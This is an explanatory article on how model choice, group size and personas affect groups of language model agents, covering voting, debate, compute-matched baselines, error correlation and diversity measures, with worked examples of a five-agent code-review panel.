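# How the choice of models, the number of agents and their personas change what groups of language model agents decide

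## What a group of language model agents is and what can be varied in it

A group of language model agents consists of several running instances of one or more language models that answer, judge or choose together. A language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that run on such models. Developers already use groups of agents in finance, defence, energy, social media and personal assistance, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). The builder of a group chooses which models it runs on, how many agents it has and what text each agent receives. These choices can change the group's answer a great deal or hardly at all.

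### Agents, prompts and personas

An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own prompt, and sometimes its own memory and tools. The prompt is the text the model receives before it writes anything. It includes the question, any accompanying documents, and usually some fixed text from the developer. That fixed text can contain a persona, which describes who the agent should be ("you are a senior doctor"), or an instruction, which gives it a task or goal ("reject the claim unless two documents support it"). Developers often combine the two in one sentence, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the answer.

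*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by its underlying model, its system prompt or persona, its decoding strategy and its tools. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the decoding strategy is the rule for picking one. The pick depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives much the same text every time. At 0.7 or 1, it sometimes picks a less likely token. One different word early on can change the reasoning that follows, so two runs may end on different answers.

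This randomness lets one model act as many agents. The developer can send the same question to the model in five separate calls. Each call behaves like a separate participant because it contains no text from the others unless the developer adds it. A group that runs on one model is a single-model group, even if its agents have different prompts, and a group that runs on two or more models is a mixed-model group.

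The number of agents in a group is not the same as the number of model calls it makes. Five agents make five calls if they vote once and fifteen if they go through three rounds, and the cost of running the group depends on the number of calls.

### A panel of five

Suppose a software company lets a panel of five agents decide whether a change to its product goes live. Each agent receives the changed lines of code, the engineer's description and the results of the automated tests, and answers "approve" or "hold". The change goes live if at least three agents approve.

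The designer of this panel could run all five agents on one model or spread them over several, and could have three agents or fifteen. All of them could receive the same prompt. Or one could get the persona of a security engineer and another that of a sceptic, while a third gets no persona at all, only the instruction to hold every change that lacks a test. Models, number and prompts are the three things a designer varies, and they are awkward to study apart. Replacing two of the five agents with a different model makes the panel more varied, but it also raises or lowers the panel's average skill, so a better result afterwards could come from either. (Whether mixing models helps at all is still in dispute.)

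### Common arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the agents answer without seeing each other and a program counts the answers. The majority answer is a sampled vote. When one model makes all the attempts, researchers call this self-consistency, a name from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning 40 times for each question, discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B model got 56.5% correct with a single temperature-zero answer and 74.4% with the vote. The method works only where a program can check whether two answers are the same, as it can with numbers and multiple-choice letters. Essays would need some further measure of agreement.

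In a debate, agents read each other's answers and may revise their own over one or more rounds. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, illustrate this with a problem about the total number of gems in a treasure chest, which holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answers 225 and the other 595, the correct total (175 + 140 + 280). After reading the other solution, the first agent corrects its number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 one round later. A vote usually closes the debate, so Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, treat the sampled vote as a debate with zero rounds. On the software panel, an agent that had approved a change could switch to "hold" after reading a colleague's remark that the change deletes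 a check on user input.

A group can also have a chair, an agent that reads the others' answers and produces the group's answer, either by selecting one of them or by writing a new one. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, tried both. In one version, a panel of judge models compared the candidate answers in pairs and picked the best. In another, a single model combined all the candidates into a new text. An aggregator is anything that turns many answers into one, whether a counting rule, a judge or a writer.

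Finally, agents can meet in pairs with nobody collecting the answers. Flint and colleagues studied this with the naming game. At each step a program picks two agents at random, and each produces a word from a short list. Both agents gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes a record of its recent meetings, with the two words, whether they matched, and the score. The rules don't reward agreement across the whole population, but in nearly all runs all the agents end up using the same word. To simulate large populations with less computation, the researchers extracted the model's word probabilities for every possible memory in advance and drew words from those, after checking that the results matched those of live models. A company would have a similar arrangement if hundreds of its review agents settled between themselves, two at a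 time, what counts as a "minor" change.

### Questions with a right answer and choices without one

Some questions that a panel decides have a correct answer, such as maths problems, medical exam questions and whether a software change contains a fault. If the panel approves a faulty change, a later crash may prove it wrong. Other questions can't be settled by any later event, such as whether a feature that customers want justifies a slightly slower page. Many moral judgments, the choice of a price and the choice of a convention are also of this kind. A real panel often faces both kinds in one decision, since "approve" may mean "there is no fault" or "there is a small risk and it is worth taking".

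When a task has an answer key, researchers can count how often a group is right and compare that with one agent. Without a key, they can only record what the group chooses, how consistently it chooses it, and whether its members would have chosen the same thing alone. If five agents separately find the same fault, their agreement gives some reason to believe the fault exists, but if they prefer the same trade-off, it shows only that they share a preference.

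No option in the naming game is correct, so agents' choices can't be scored for accuracy. In the simulations of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), populations choosing between the letters Q and M settled on M in all 40 runs, which is clearly not chance, while populations choosing between F and J settled on F in 24 of 40. Flint and colleagues later found that populations of 24 agents on the models Qwen and Phi converged on "her" over "his", while populations on GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his". Single agents on all four models started with nearly the same preference, so testing them alone would have missed this difference. Researchers call it collective bias when a group tends to settle on one option and its members' individual preferences do not explain why.

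So a designer who reads that voting raises scores on maths problems learns very little about whether five agents will set a sensible tolerance for risk. In Maryanskyy's experiment, three different frontier models voted for the best of their own answers across 42 tasks, and the winners beat a single-model baseline 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. Maryanskyy suggests that the theory behind voting may not apply to open-ended writing, where "correct" has no clear definition.

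### The calculation that motivates groups

For questions with a right answer, a short piece of arithmetic explains the appeal of groups. Suppose each of the five agents on the panel judges a change correctly 70% of the time, and suppose their errors are independent, so that one agent's mistake on a change makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The majority is right when three, four or five agents are right:

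$$10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five agents are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. If each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

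With more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the right one even if each agent is right less than half the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered, so the right answer still gets the most votes. Choi and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that if the right answer is the most likely single answer, the vote becomes almost certain to pick it as agents are added. It follows that if a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding agents makes the group more likely to choose it. The *Guide*'s unqualified statement that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples is therefore too strong.

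The weak point is independence, which agents can lack even if they never see each other's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats it as a standard mistake to infer independence from a lack of mutual influence. Voters who share evidence, concepts or methods still err together, because a common cause misleads them all in the same way. Five agents on one model share nearly everything, from the training data to the test results in the prompt.

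Suppose the panel's 70% is an average over two kinds of change. Each agent is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the changes, and 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, which contain a kind of fault the model tends to overlook. The majority is then right on about 99% of the first group and about 1% of the second, or 75% overall. Most of the expected gain is lost, and adding a thousand more agents of the same kind would not raise the figure above 75%.

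Choi and colleagues measured a similar effect. On exam questions in professional medicine, one agent running the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.7%, and a vote of five copies scored 79.4%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have scored 93% or higher. On arithmetic, however, voting raised the same model's score from 81.4% to 99%. A plausible explanation is that arithmetic errors are mostly slips that differ from run to run, whereas all five copies have the same gaps in medical knowledge. Researchers express this overlap in errors as a correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, and convert it into an effective number of agents.

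A group that mixes models may share fewer errors, though different models also have a good deal in common. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, Maryanskyy found ties in 34.9% of contests between models of the same family and 28.8% of contests between models of different families. The difference is real but not large, and ties are at best an indirect sign of shared errors, since two good answers can also tie.

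### Where the ideas come from

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first jury theorem in 1785. It says that if voters choose between two options, each has the same probability above one half of being right, and their votes are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. The theorem covers only decisions that can be correct or incorrect. Later theorists kept the framework but doubted the conclusion that large groups approach certainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls the idea of an infallible large group untenable.

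A second question is who should be in the group. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers can beat a team of the best ones, because the best tend to resemble each other and get stuck in the same places. Papers on mixed-model groups often cite this result. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that their theorem amounts to little more than its assumptions, which are that no single solver always finds the best solution, all of them together always do, and extra copies of one solver add nothing. She also reran their simulation with teams built to be as diverse as possible, and these did worse than the median random team.

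Thompson objected that the assumption about copies was artificial because people, unlike algorithms, are never exact duplicates. But the assumption is nearly true of agents that run on one model at temperature zero with the same prompt. Sampling makes the agents differ, and the medicine and arithmetic scores suggest that how much they differ depends on the question.

The debate papers of 2023 brought these ideas to language models, though their results are now dated. Du and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, mostly with three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic, a single agent scored 67%, a majority vote 69% and debate 81.8%. On grade-school maths the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but with a hundred problems and a margin of error of about four points either way, debate's gain over voting could be luck. The paper also briefly tested personas and mixed models. Giving agents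 the personas of a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the score on a general knowledge test from 71.1% to 74.2%, again within the margin of error. A debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard solved 17 of 20 problems, while the two alone had solved 14 and 11. Du and colleagues also noted that debates sometimes ended with every agent confidently affirming the same wrong answer, and that a debate takes considerably more computation than a single answer.

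## Checking whether a group beats one agent on the same budget

A designer's first decision is whether to use a group at all. Comparing a group's score with a single agent's on the same questions is usually unfair, because the group makes more model calls. The software panel makes fifteen calls in a three-round debate, while the single agent makes one. Extra calls can raise a score even when the agents never communicate, as the 40-sample vote on grade-school maths showed. If the panel scores higher, the improvement could come from the discussion or just from the fourteen extra calls.

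A fair comparison uses a matched budget, where the group and the single agent get the same amount of computation, usually counted in tokens or model calls.

### Separating the vote from the debate

Choi and colleagues had five agents answer each question and then debate it, and compared the majority answer before the debate with the majority answer after it. The first vote is a good baseline because the debate starts from the same answers, so any change must come from the debate. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks that cover arithmetic, maths, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments of which answer people prefer.

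*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averages the published results across fourteen pairs of model and benchmark. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, the vote of five 74.7%, and a two-round debate 71.5%. A researcher who compared the debate only with the single run would report a gain of 4.5 points, even though the debate scored about three points lower than the vote.

The results varied a lot by task. The debate beat the vote in six of the fourteen pairs, but never by more than 2.7 points. Its worst loss was on arithmetic with Qwen, where it scored 76%, compared with 99% for the vote and 81.4% for a single agent. With a third round, the debate's score fell to 67%.

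Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as points spread over the possible answers, and an agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the points. In every round, the agent adds one point for each answer it reads, including its own. Suppose all five agents start with six points on the right answer and four on a wrong one. The five answers will on average contain three right and two wrong ones, so an agent ends the round with nine points out of fifteen on the right answer, which is still 60%. A particular debate may move the agents up or down, but their average belief in the right answer stays where it was. (Mathematicians call this a martingale.)

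The agents in this model only count answers and don't weigh the arguments in each other's messages. The model therefore explains why a debate can fail to help, but it can't show that every debate must fail.

Copying can hurt the group even if the average agent gets no worse. The software panel's rise from 70% to 84% depended on its agents making independent errors. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if the agents copy one another at random until all five agree, the group is right only 70% of the time, because its answer is in effect one agent's answer.

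### Counting the tokens

PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, is both a method for fair comparisons and an audit of published ones. It distinguishes four kinds of baseline, meaning the rival that a group has to beat:

- a greedy answer, which is one call at temperature zero
- a sampled vote, with no check that both sides spent the same
- a matched baseline, for which researchers hold at least one resource equal or set the same ceiling for both sides
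- a cost curve, for which researchers measure the rival at many budgets and read off its accuracy at the group's cost

Budgets can rarely be matched exactly, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a rule that depends on which side used more. A group has shown a gain over a rival if it beats one that used at least as much. If it fails to beat a rival that used no more, it has no advantage at that budget. If it beats a rival that used less, the result doesn't settle whether the group is better on the same budget. All six wins for debate in Choi and colleagues' data leave this question open, because the vote of five used a much smaller budget than the debate.

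To find out how large the vote should have been, a designer can use this formula:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

Here $K$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the number of rounds, including the first, in which the agents answer alone, and $r$ is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of prompt and answer. $k$ is the number of independent samples from one agent that use as many tokens as the whole debate. The first term counts the calls, and the second accounts for the extra reading from the second round on, when each agent reads the latest answers of the other $K-1$ agents.

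Suppose the software panel has a prompt of 400 tokens and its agents write answers of 400 tokens, so $r = 0.5$. Five agents over two rounds make ten calls of 800 tokens each, or 8,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads four answers of 400 tokens, which adds another 8,000. The total is 16,000 tokens, enough for 20 single-agent samples:

$$k = 5 \times 2 + 1 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 20$$

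So the fair comparison for this debate is a vote of 20 samples, rather than one answer or a vote of five. The number rises to 35 with three rounds and 65 with five. If every agent receives the full transcript each round instead of only the latest answers, the number for five rounds is 150.

The formula gives an estimate for planning, but a log of the tokens actually used is better. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a three-round debate among five agents used about as many tokens as 22 samples.

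Besides tokens, a group and a single agent can differ in price, waiting time and access to tools. Model providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, and most of the extra tokens in a debate are read, so the difference in price can be smaller than the difference in tokens. A debate also takes longer than independent samples, because each round has to wait for the previous one, while the samples can all run at once. In one comparison in the audited literature, the two sides scored 96.51% and 57.0% but had unequal tools, so it was impossible to tell from the scores what the agents' cooperation had contributed.

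### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this scheme to nine published studies with 516 group configurations. Five of the studies compared their groups with both a greedy answer and a sampled vote, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. The group beat the greedy answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled vote. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the greedy answer had been large enough to stand out from chance.

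Against sampled and matched baselines combined, the groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate, and they failed to beat the baseline in 74% of 474 comparisons. They trailed sampled votes by 5.1 points but matched baselines by only 1.2, and the matched figure comes from just two studies. In the larger one, by Tran and Kiela, the groups trailed by 0.7 points, but they led by 0.2 if we exclude an arrangement in which a single agent refines its own work. The audit is stronger evidence that groups have no general advantage than that they lower accuracy.

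The sample is also small and unbalanced. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, and one paper supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Without that paper, the average deficit shrinks from 4.2 to 2.9 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a search protocol and says the averages describe this collection, not the whole literature. Under his statistical model, a new study could still find a gain.

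Even so, the audit is a reason to be wary of results reported by a method's inventors. Ke and colleagues reported that their system beat their own baselines by 8.9 points, but the audit later found it 2.4 points behind. Only the study by Wunderlich and colleagues has a positive average, with groups two points ahead. It contributes just two configurations, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi read from cost curves without an exact match for each question.

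Nearly all the evidence comes from benchmark questions with an answer key. Eighteen configurations were tested on longer software and command-line tasks, where the groups scored 4.2 points lower than a single agent.

### Revising alone and revising together

Sampling a single agent many times and taking a vote gives it more attempts, but a debate also lets each agent reconsider its answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of reconsidering from the effect of reading other agents' answers. They ran ten copies of a model for three rounds. In the debate, every agent read the reasoning and answers of the other nine before it revised its own. In "isolated self-correction", every agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. Both versions ended with a vote among all ten agents.

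The test questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of exam questions in college physics, college mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the tokens used per question.

| Task | Model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
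|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

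In the first two results for Qwen on GSM-Hard, accuracy was more than twice as high with debate. But the agents did slightly better still without reading each other's answers, using less than a third as many tokens. Self-correction was more accurate than debate in all six rows, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used fewer tokens every time, so the comparison counts against debate even though the budgets were unequal.

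Qwen's maths results also show that improvement doesn't always come from voting. In the first round, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7% of the problems, so picking among those answers could not have scored higher. After two rounds of private revision, the team scored 61.0%, so most of the improvement must have come from the second and third attempts. A fair test should compare the group with a single agent that has time to check its work, as well as with a vote.

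Bertalanič and Fortuna also told one agent to work carefully and verify its answer, and gave it ten times the usual output limit. On MMLU-Hard, the single Qwen agent matched the self-correcting team's score of 66.7% with 619 tokens, about a tenth as many as the team used. On GSM-Hard it scored only 43.5%, well below the team. Ministral did worse on GSM-Hard with this prompt than with the ordinary one, scoring 18.7% instead of 24.7%.

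Ministral collapsed in the maths debates even though its agents often started with the right answer. An agent with the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading its peers' responses. In 96 of the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, at least one debating agent had started with the right answer.

Mixing models mostly didn't help. Bertalanič and Fortuna built teams with five agents from each of two models. Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7% in debate on GSM-Hard, worse than either model's own team, and 48.3% on MMLU-Hard, against 60.7% for Qwen alone. Llama and Ministral scored 48.0% on MMLU-Hard, against 62.0% for Ministral alone. On GSM-Hard, however, the same pair reached 62.0% in debate, compared with 39.3% for Llama's own debating team, 20.7% for Ministral's, and 50.0% for the mixed team when its agents exchanged no messages. This large gain comes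 from a single run on 100 problems.

Some evidence favors debate when the models are stronger reasoners. With Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning before answering, debate scored 90% on MMLU-Hard, self-correction 87%, and a vote on the first answers 86%. However, the test had only 100 questions, and a single agent scored 85% on about a fifteenth of the debate's budget. On GSM-Hard, debate again came last of the three methods.

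### A benchmark on which debate comes out ahead

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found better results for debate. It compared a two-round debate among three agents with a vote of five samples on seven text benchmarks, using up to 500 questions from each. Debate had the higher average for four of the five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the average was 68.7% with debate and 68.2% with the vote.

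These budgets don't match either. By the formula above, such a debate uses the same budget as $6 + 6r$ samples, which is always more than five and comes to nine if $r = 0.5$. A vote of nine might or might not have closed the half-point gap, so these results don't show whether the debate would win on an equal budget.

On questions about images, debate beat the vote for all five models that Li and colleagues tested, and the margins were larger, at 2.1 to 5.2 points. But the vote was a weak baseline here. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.4% when it answered directly and 26.0% when prompted to reason step by step. The vote, which combined step-by-step answers, scored 27.0%. GPT-4o-mini averaged 44.3% across the image benchmarks with one direct answer, 43.7% with debate and 39.9% with the vote. A designer would therefore do better to find the best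 prompt for a single agent first and build the vote from that.

### When every agent has read the same material

All five agents on the software panel receive the same material. If one of them tells the others that a test failed, it tells them something they already have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this as a theorem. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $S$ the material that everyone has, $X_1, \dots, X_K$ the evidence that only agent 1, only agent 2 and so on has, and $H$ the transcript of the discussion. Then

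$$I(Y; H \mid S) \le I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_K \mid S)$$

The left side measures how much the transcript reveals about the answer to a reader who already knows $S$, and the right side measures how much the private evidence reveals to the same reader. The agents write the transcript from the shared material, their private evidence and random word choices, and the random choices contain no information about the answer. If there is no private evidence, the right side is zero, and so is the left.

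The theorem assumes a perfect reader who draws every possible conclusion from $S$. A language model may overlook a fault until another agent mentions it, so debate may still help. But discussing shared material is just one way to use computation on it, and the alternatives include drawing more samples or reasoning for longer. The theorem also applies less neatly to mixed-model groups, because models with different training may know different facts, which act like private evidence.

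Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting by running Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark. A debate of five agents over three rounds scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 sampled answers scored 58.1% using 13,982. The margin of error on the difference runs from 6.5 points in the vote's favour to 3.5 in the debate's, so debate may have a small advantage but is unlikely to have a large one. Debate was also much worse at signalling doubt, because all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

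### When the evidence is split between agents

Discussion can add information if the agents hold different evidence. Suppose a change is safe only if a setting in the code matches a setting on the server, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off. An agent that sees only one setting can only guess whether the change is safe, but two agents that see different settings can be certain once they share what they see. A vote among agents that each see only one setting can't provide that certainty, however many agents vote.

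Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used a hidden profile task to test whether language models make good use of such an exchange. Stasser and Titus used this kind of task in 1985, in social psychology, to study how human groups pool information. Five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four criteria that favour the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of these. The group can find the right candidate only if its members report what they alone know.

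On 200 such problems, Llama 3.1 8B produced these results:

| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote of five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 samples with partial evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate of five agents with partial evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
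| Random guess | 25.0% | none |

The debate beat both votes. The larger vote did worse than the smaller one because most agents start out favouring the wrong candidate. But the debate was still worse than guessing, and the agents did better when a program replaced their colleagues' messages with messages about unrelated problems. These results give little evidence that the agents learned much from each other.

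The transcripts suggest why. The agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of the problems. In the first round, 79% of the answers named the wrong candidate, and when all five agents agreed on that candidate, an agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time. In a smaller test, groups using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B solved none of 50 problems, although the same model solved all of them when it had the full evidence. In the group test, 94% of the text it wrote was private thinking that the other agents never saw.

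Both models are small and the problems are artificial, so stronger agents may share evidence more reliably. But the difficulty isn't unique to this experiment. Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado also address it in *Systematic failures in collective reasoning under distributed information in multi-agent LLMs*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

For the software panel, this is a strong argument against giving one agent the code, another the test results and a third the customer's contract just to divide the labour. If everything fits into one prompt and nothing prevents one agent from seeing it all, the designer should try a single agent first. If the evidence has to stay divided, for example because some of it is confidential, the program can require each agent to list all the facts it is allowed to share before anyone proposes an answer.

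New information can also come from outside the group, as when an agent runs the changed code and reports that it crashes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a version of this on 80 programming problems, with agents that held different evidence and a checker that tested their work. Scores were 8.7 points higher with debate than with irrelevant messages, but the margin of error ranged from a 1.3-point loss to an 18.8-point gain. A single agent can run code too, so a fair comparison has to give it the same checker.

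## Choosing the number of agents

On questions with a right answer, the first few copies of a model usually raise a group's score, but later ones add little because copies tend to be wrong on the same questions. The extra copies mostly just cost money when the agents vote, and they can also lower the score when the agents discuss the question.

### How shared errors limit a group

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far two agents tend to be wrong on the same items, from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (identical ones). If each agent is wrong with probability $p$ and both are wrong together with probability $b$, then

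$$\rho = \frac{b - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The term $p^2$ is how often two agents would both be wrong if their errors were independent. In the version of the software panel whose agents are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the changes and 10% of the time on the rest, each agent is wrong on 30% of all changes. Two agents are both wrong on 1% of the easier changes and 81% of the harder ones, or 21% overall. The correlation is (0.21 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.57.

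The effective number of agents turns this correlation into a count. Suppose the agents estimate how many milliseconds a change adds to a page's loading time, and a program averages their estimates. If all the estimates are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation, the average of $N$ estimates is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

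If the correlation between the agents' errors, ρ, is 0.6, 16 agents count as 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.6) = 1.6 independent agents. If ρ is 0.2, they count as 4. If a single estimate is typically off by 10 milliseconds, the average of 16 is off by about 7.9 milliseconds at ρ = 0.6 and 5 at ρ = 0.2, compared with 2.5 if the errors were independent. The effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many the designer adds. At ρ = 0.6, five agents already count as 1.47, so the next eleven add only 0.13.

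The formula is only a guide for majority votes, because a vote counts answers instead of averaging them. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for three panels in which each agent is right 70% of the time. The "blind spot" panel is the one just described. In the "weak area" panel, each agent is always right on four sevenths of the changes and right 30% of the time on the rest.

| Agents voting | Independent errors | Blind spot | Weak area |
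|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 74.6 | 64.1 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 75.0 | 61.4 |
| 15 | 95.0 | 75.0 | 59.3 |

The blind-spot and weak-area panels have the same error correlation, 0.57, and so the same effective number of agents, yet voting helps one and harms the other. A vote among very many agents is right on exactly the changes where a single agent is more likely to be right than wrong, which are 75% of the changes for the blind-spot panel and 57% for the weak-area panel.

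### Sixteen copies against two different agents

Yang and colleagues measured how a group's accuracy on such tasks changes with its size and diversity. They ran groups of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 agents on seven benchmarks covering maths, science, logic, medicine, common sense and popular misconceptions. The agents used three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They either voted once or debated for four rounds. Each group had one of four levels of diversity: identical agents, one model with different personas, different models with the same prompt, or different models with different personas. For the two levels with a single model, Yang and colleagues ran each model separately and averaged the three results.

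| Average accuracy (%) | Vote, 2 agents | Vote, 4 | Vote, 8 | Vote, 16 | Debate, 2 | Debate, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 64.4 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Different personas | 67.5 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| Different models | 68.1 | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 64.6 | 70.8 |
| Both | 72.5 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 76.2 |

Groups of identical voters gained 3.9 points when they grew from two agents to four, but only 2.9 more when they grew from four to sixteen. The fully diverse groups gained almost nothing after eight agents. Yang and colleagues conclude that performance levels off at about four agents in groups of identical agents and at about eight in diverse groups.

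The paper's main claim, that two diverse agents match or exceed 16 identical ones, is much weaker than the averages make it look. The two diverse agents averaged 72.5% against 71.2% with voting, and 67.9% against 66.3% with debate.

In the paper's February 2026 version, a summary table gives 65.34% for the vote of 16 identical agents, but their scores on the seven benchmarks average 71.2%. Two diverse agents score higher than the 16 identical ones by either set of numbers, but other conclusions change. Four agents on different models are enough to match the 16 according to the summary table, but eight are needed according to the benchmark scores.

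The average also hides large differences between tasks. In the vote, two diverse agents scored lower than 16 identical ones on three of the seven benchmarks, with the largest gap, eight points, on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. They scored 12.9 points higher on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Without TruthfulQA, the 16 identical agents have the higher average, 72.3% to 71.7%.

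The baseline is the average of all three models, but a designer who wants identical agents would pick the best one. Yang and colleagues report separate scores for each model only on Formal Logic, a set of 126 exam questions. Two diverse agents scored 48.4% on it, while 16 copies of Qwen, the best of the three models at that group size, scored 44.4%. The difference is five questions, which could easily be luck.

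A vote between two agents can't combine their strengths. If they agree, the vote changes nothing, and if they disagree, the program has to pick one of the two answers. If it picks at random, the pair's accuracy is the average of the two agents' accuracies, so an agent at 80% and one at 60% make a pair at 70%. An exception is when one agent fails to give a readable answer and only the other's counts. The pair's good score in the vote therefore probably depends more on which models and prompts it contained than on their diversity. This reasoning doesn't apply to the debates, where the two agents could correct each other.

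The results for larger groups are better evidence for diversity, but they call for the same caution. Yang and colleagues report that, in debates on Formal Logic, eight agents on mixed models scored 53.2%, while the best single-model group scored 38.9%. But eight Llama agents with different personas scored 52.4% in a plain vote, using a quarter as many model calls as the debates.

A supplementary test suggests that adding copies of stronger models also stops helping early. On the same questions, identical agents running OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini scored 46.8% with two voters and 48.4% with 16. When the agents had different personas and debated, the score fell from 50.8% to 42.9% as the group grew. In the same test, diverse gpt-5-mini agents scored about 40 points higher than identical ones, but only because the identical agents scored between 0% and 6% on multiple-choice questions. Guessing would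 score higher, so a problem with the answer format probably caused the low scores.

### Measuring variety without an answer key

Yang and colleagues explain why scores level off as a group grows using the idea of an effective channel, a source of information that doesn't repeat what the others provide. If each channel reveals a share α of the evidence still missing, then $K$ channels leave $(1-\alpha)^K$ of it hidden. With α = 0.5, one channel leaves half, two leave a quarter and three leave an eighth. The gains shrink quickly, as they do in the measured scores. But the formula assumes that the channels reveal evidence independently, so a designer can't use it to work out how many channels a real group has.

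For that they propose K*, which a program can calculate from the agents' texts alone:

1. An embedding model turns each agent's full answer, including its reasoning, into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions.
2. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It puts these values in a square table with one row and one column per agent.
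3. It divides the table by the number of agents and calculates its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. These add up to 1, and each is the share of the answers' content that lies along one independent direction.
4. It combines the shares into one number:

$$K^* = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j} \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j$$

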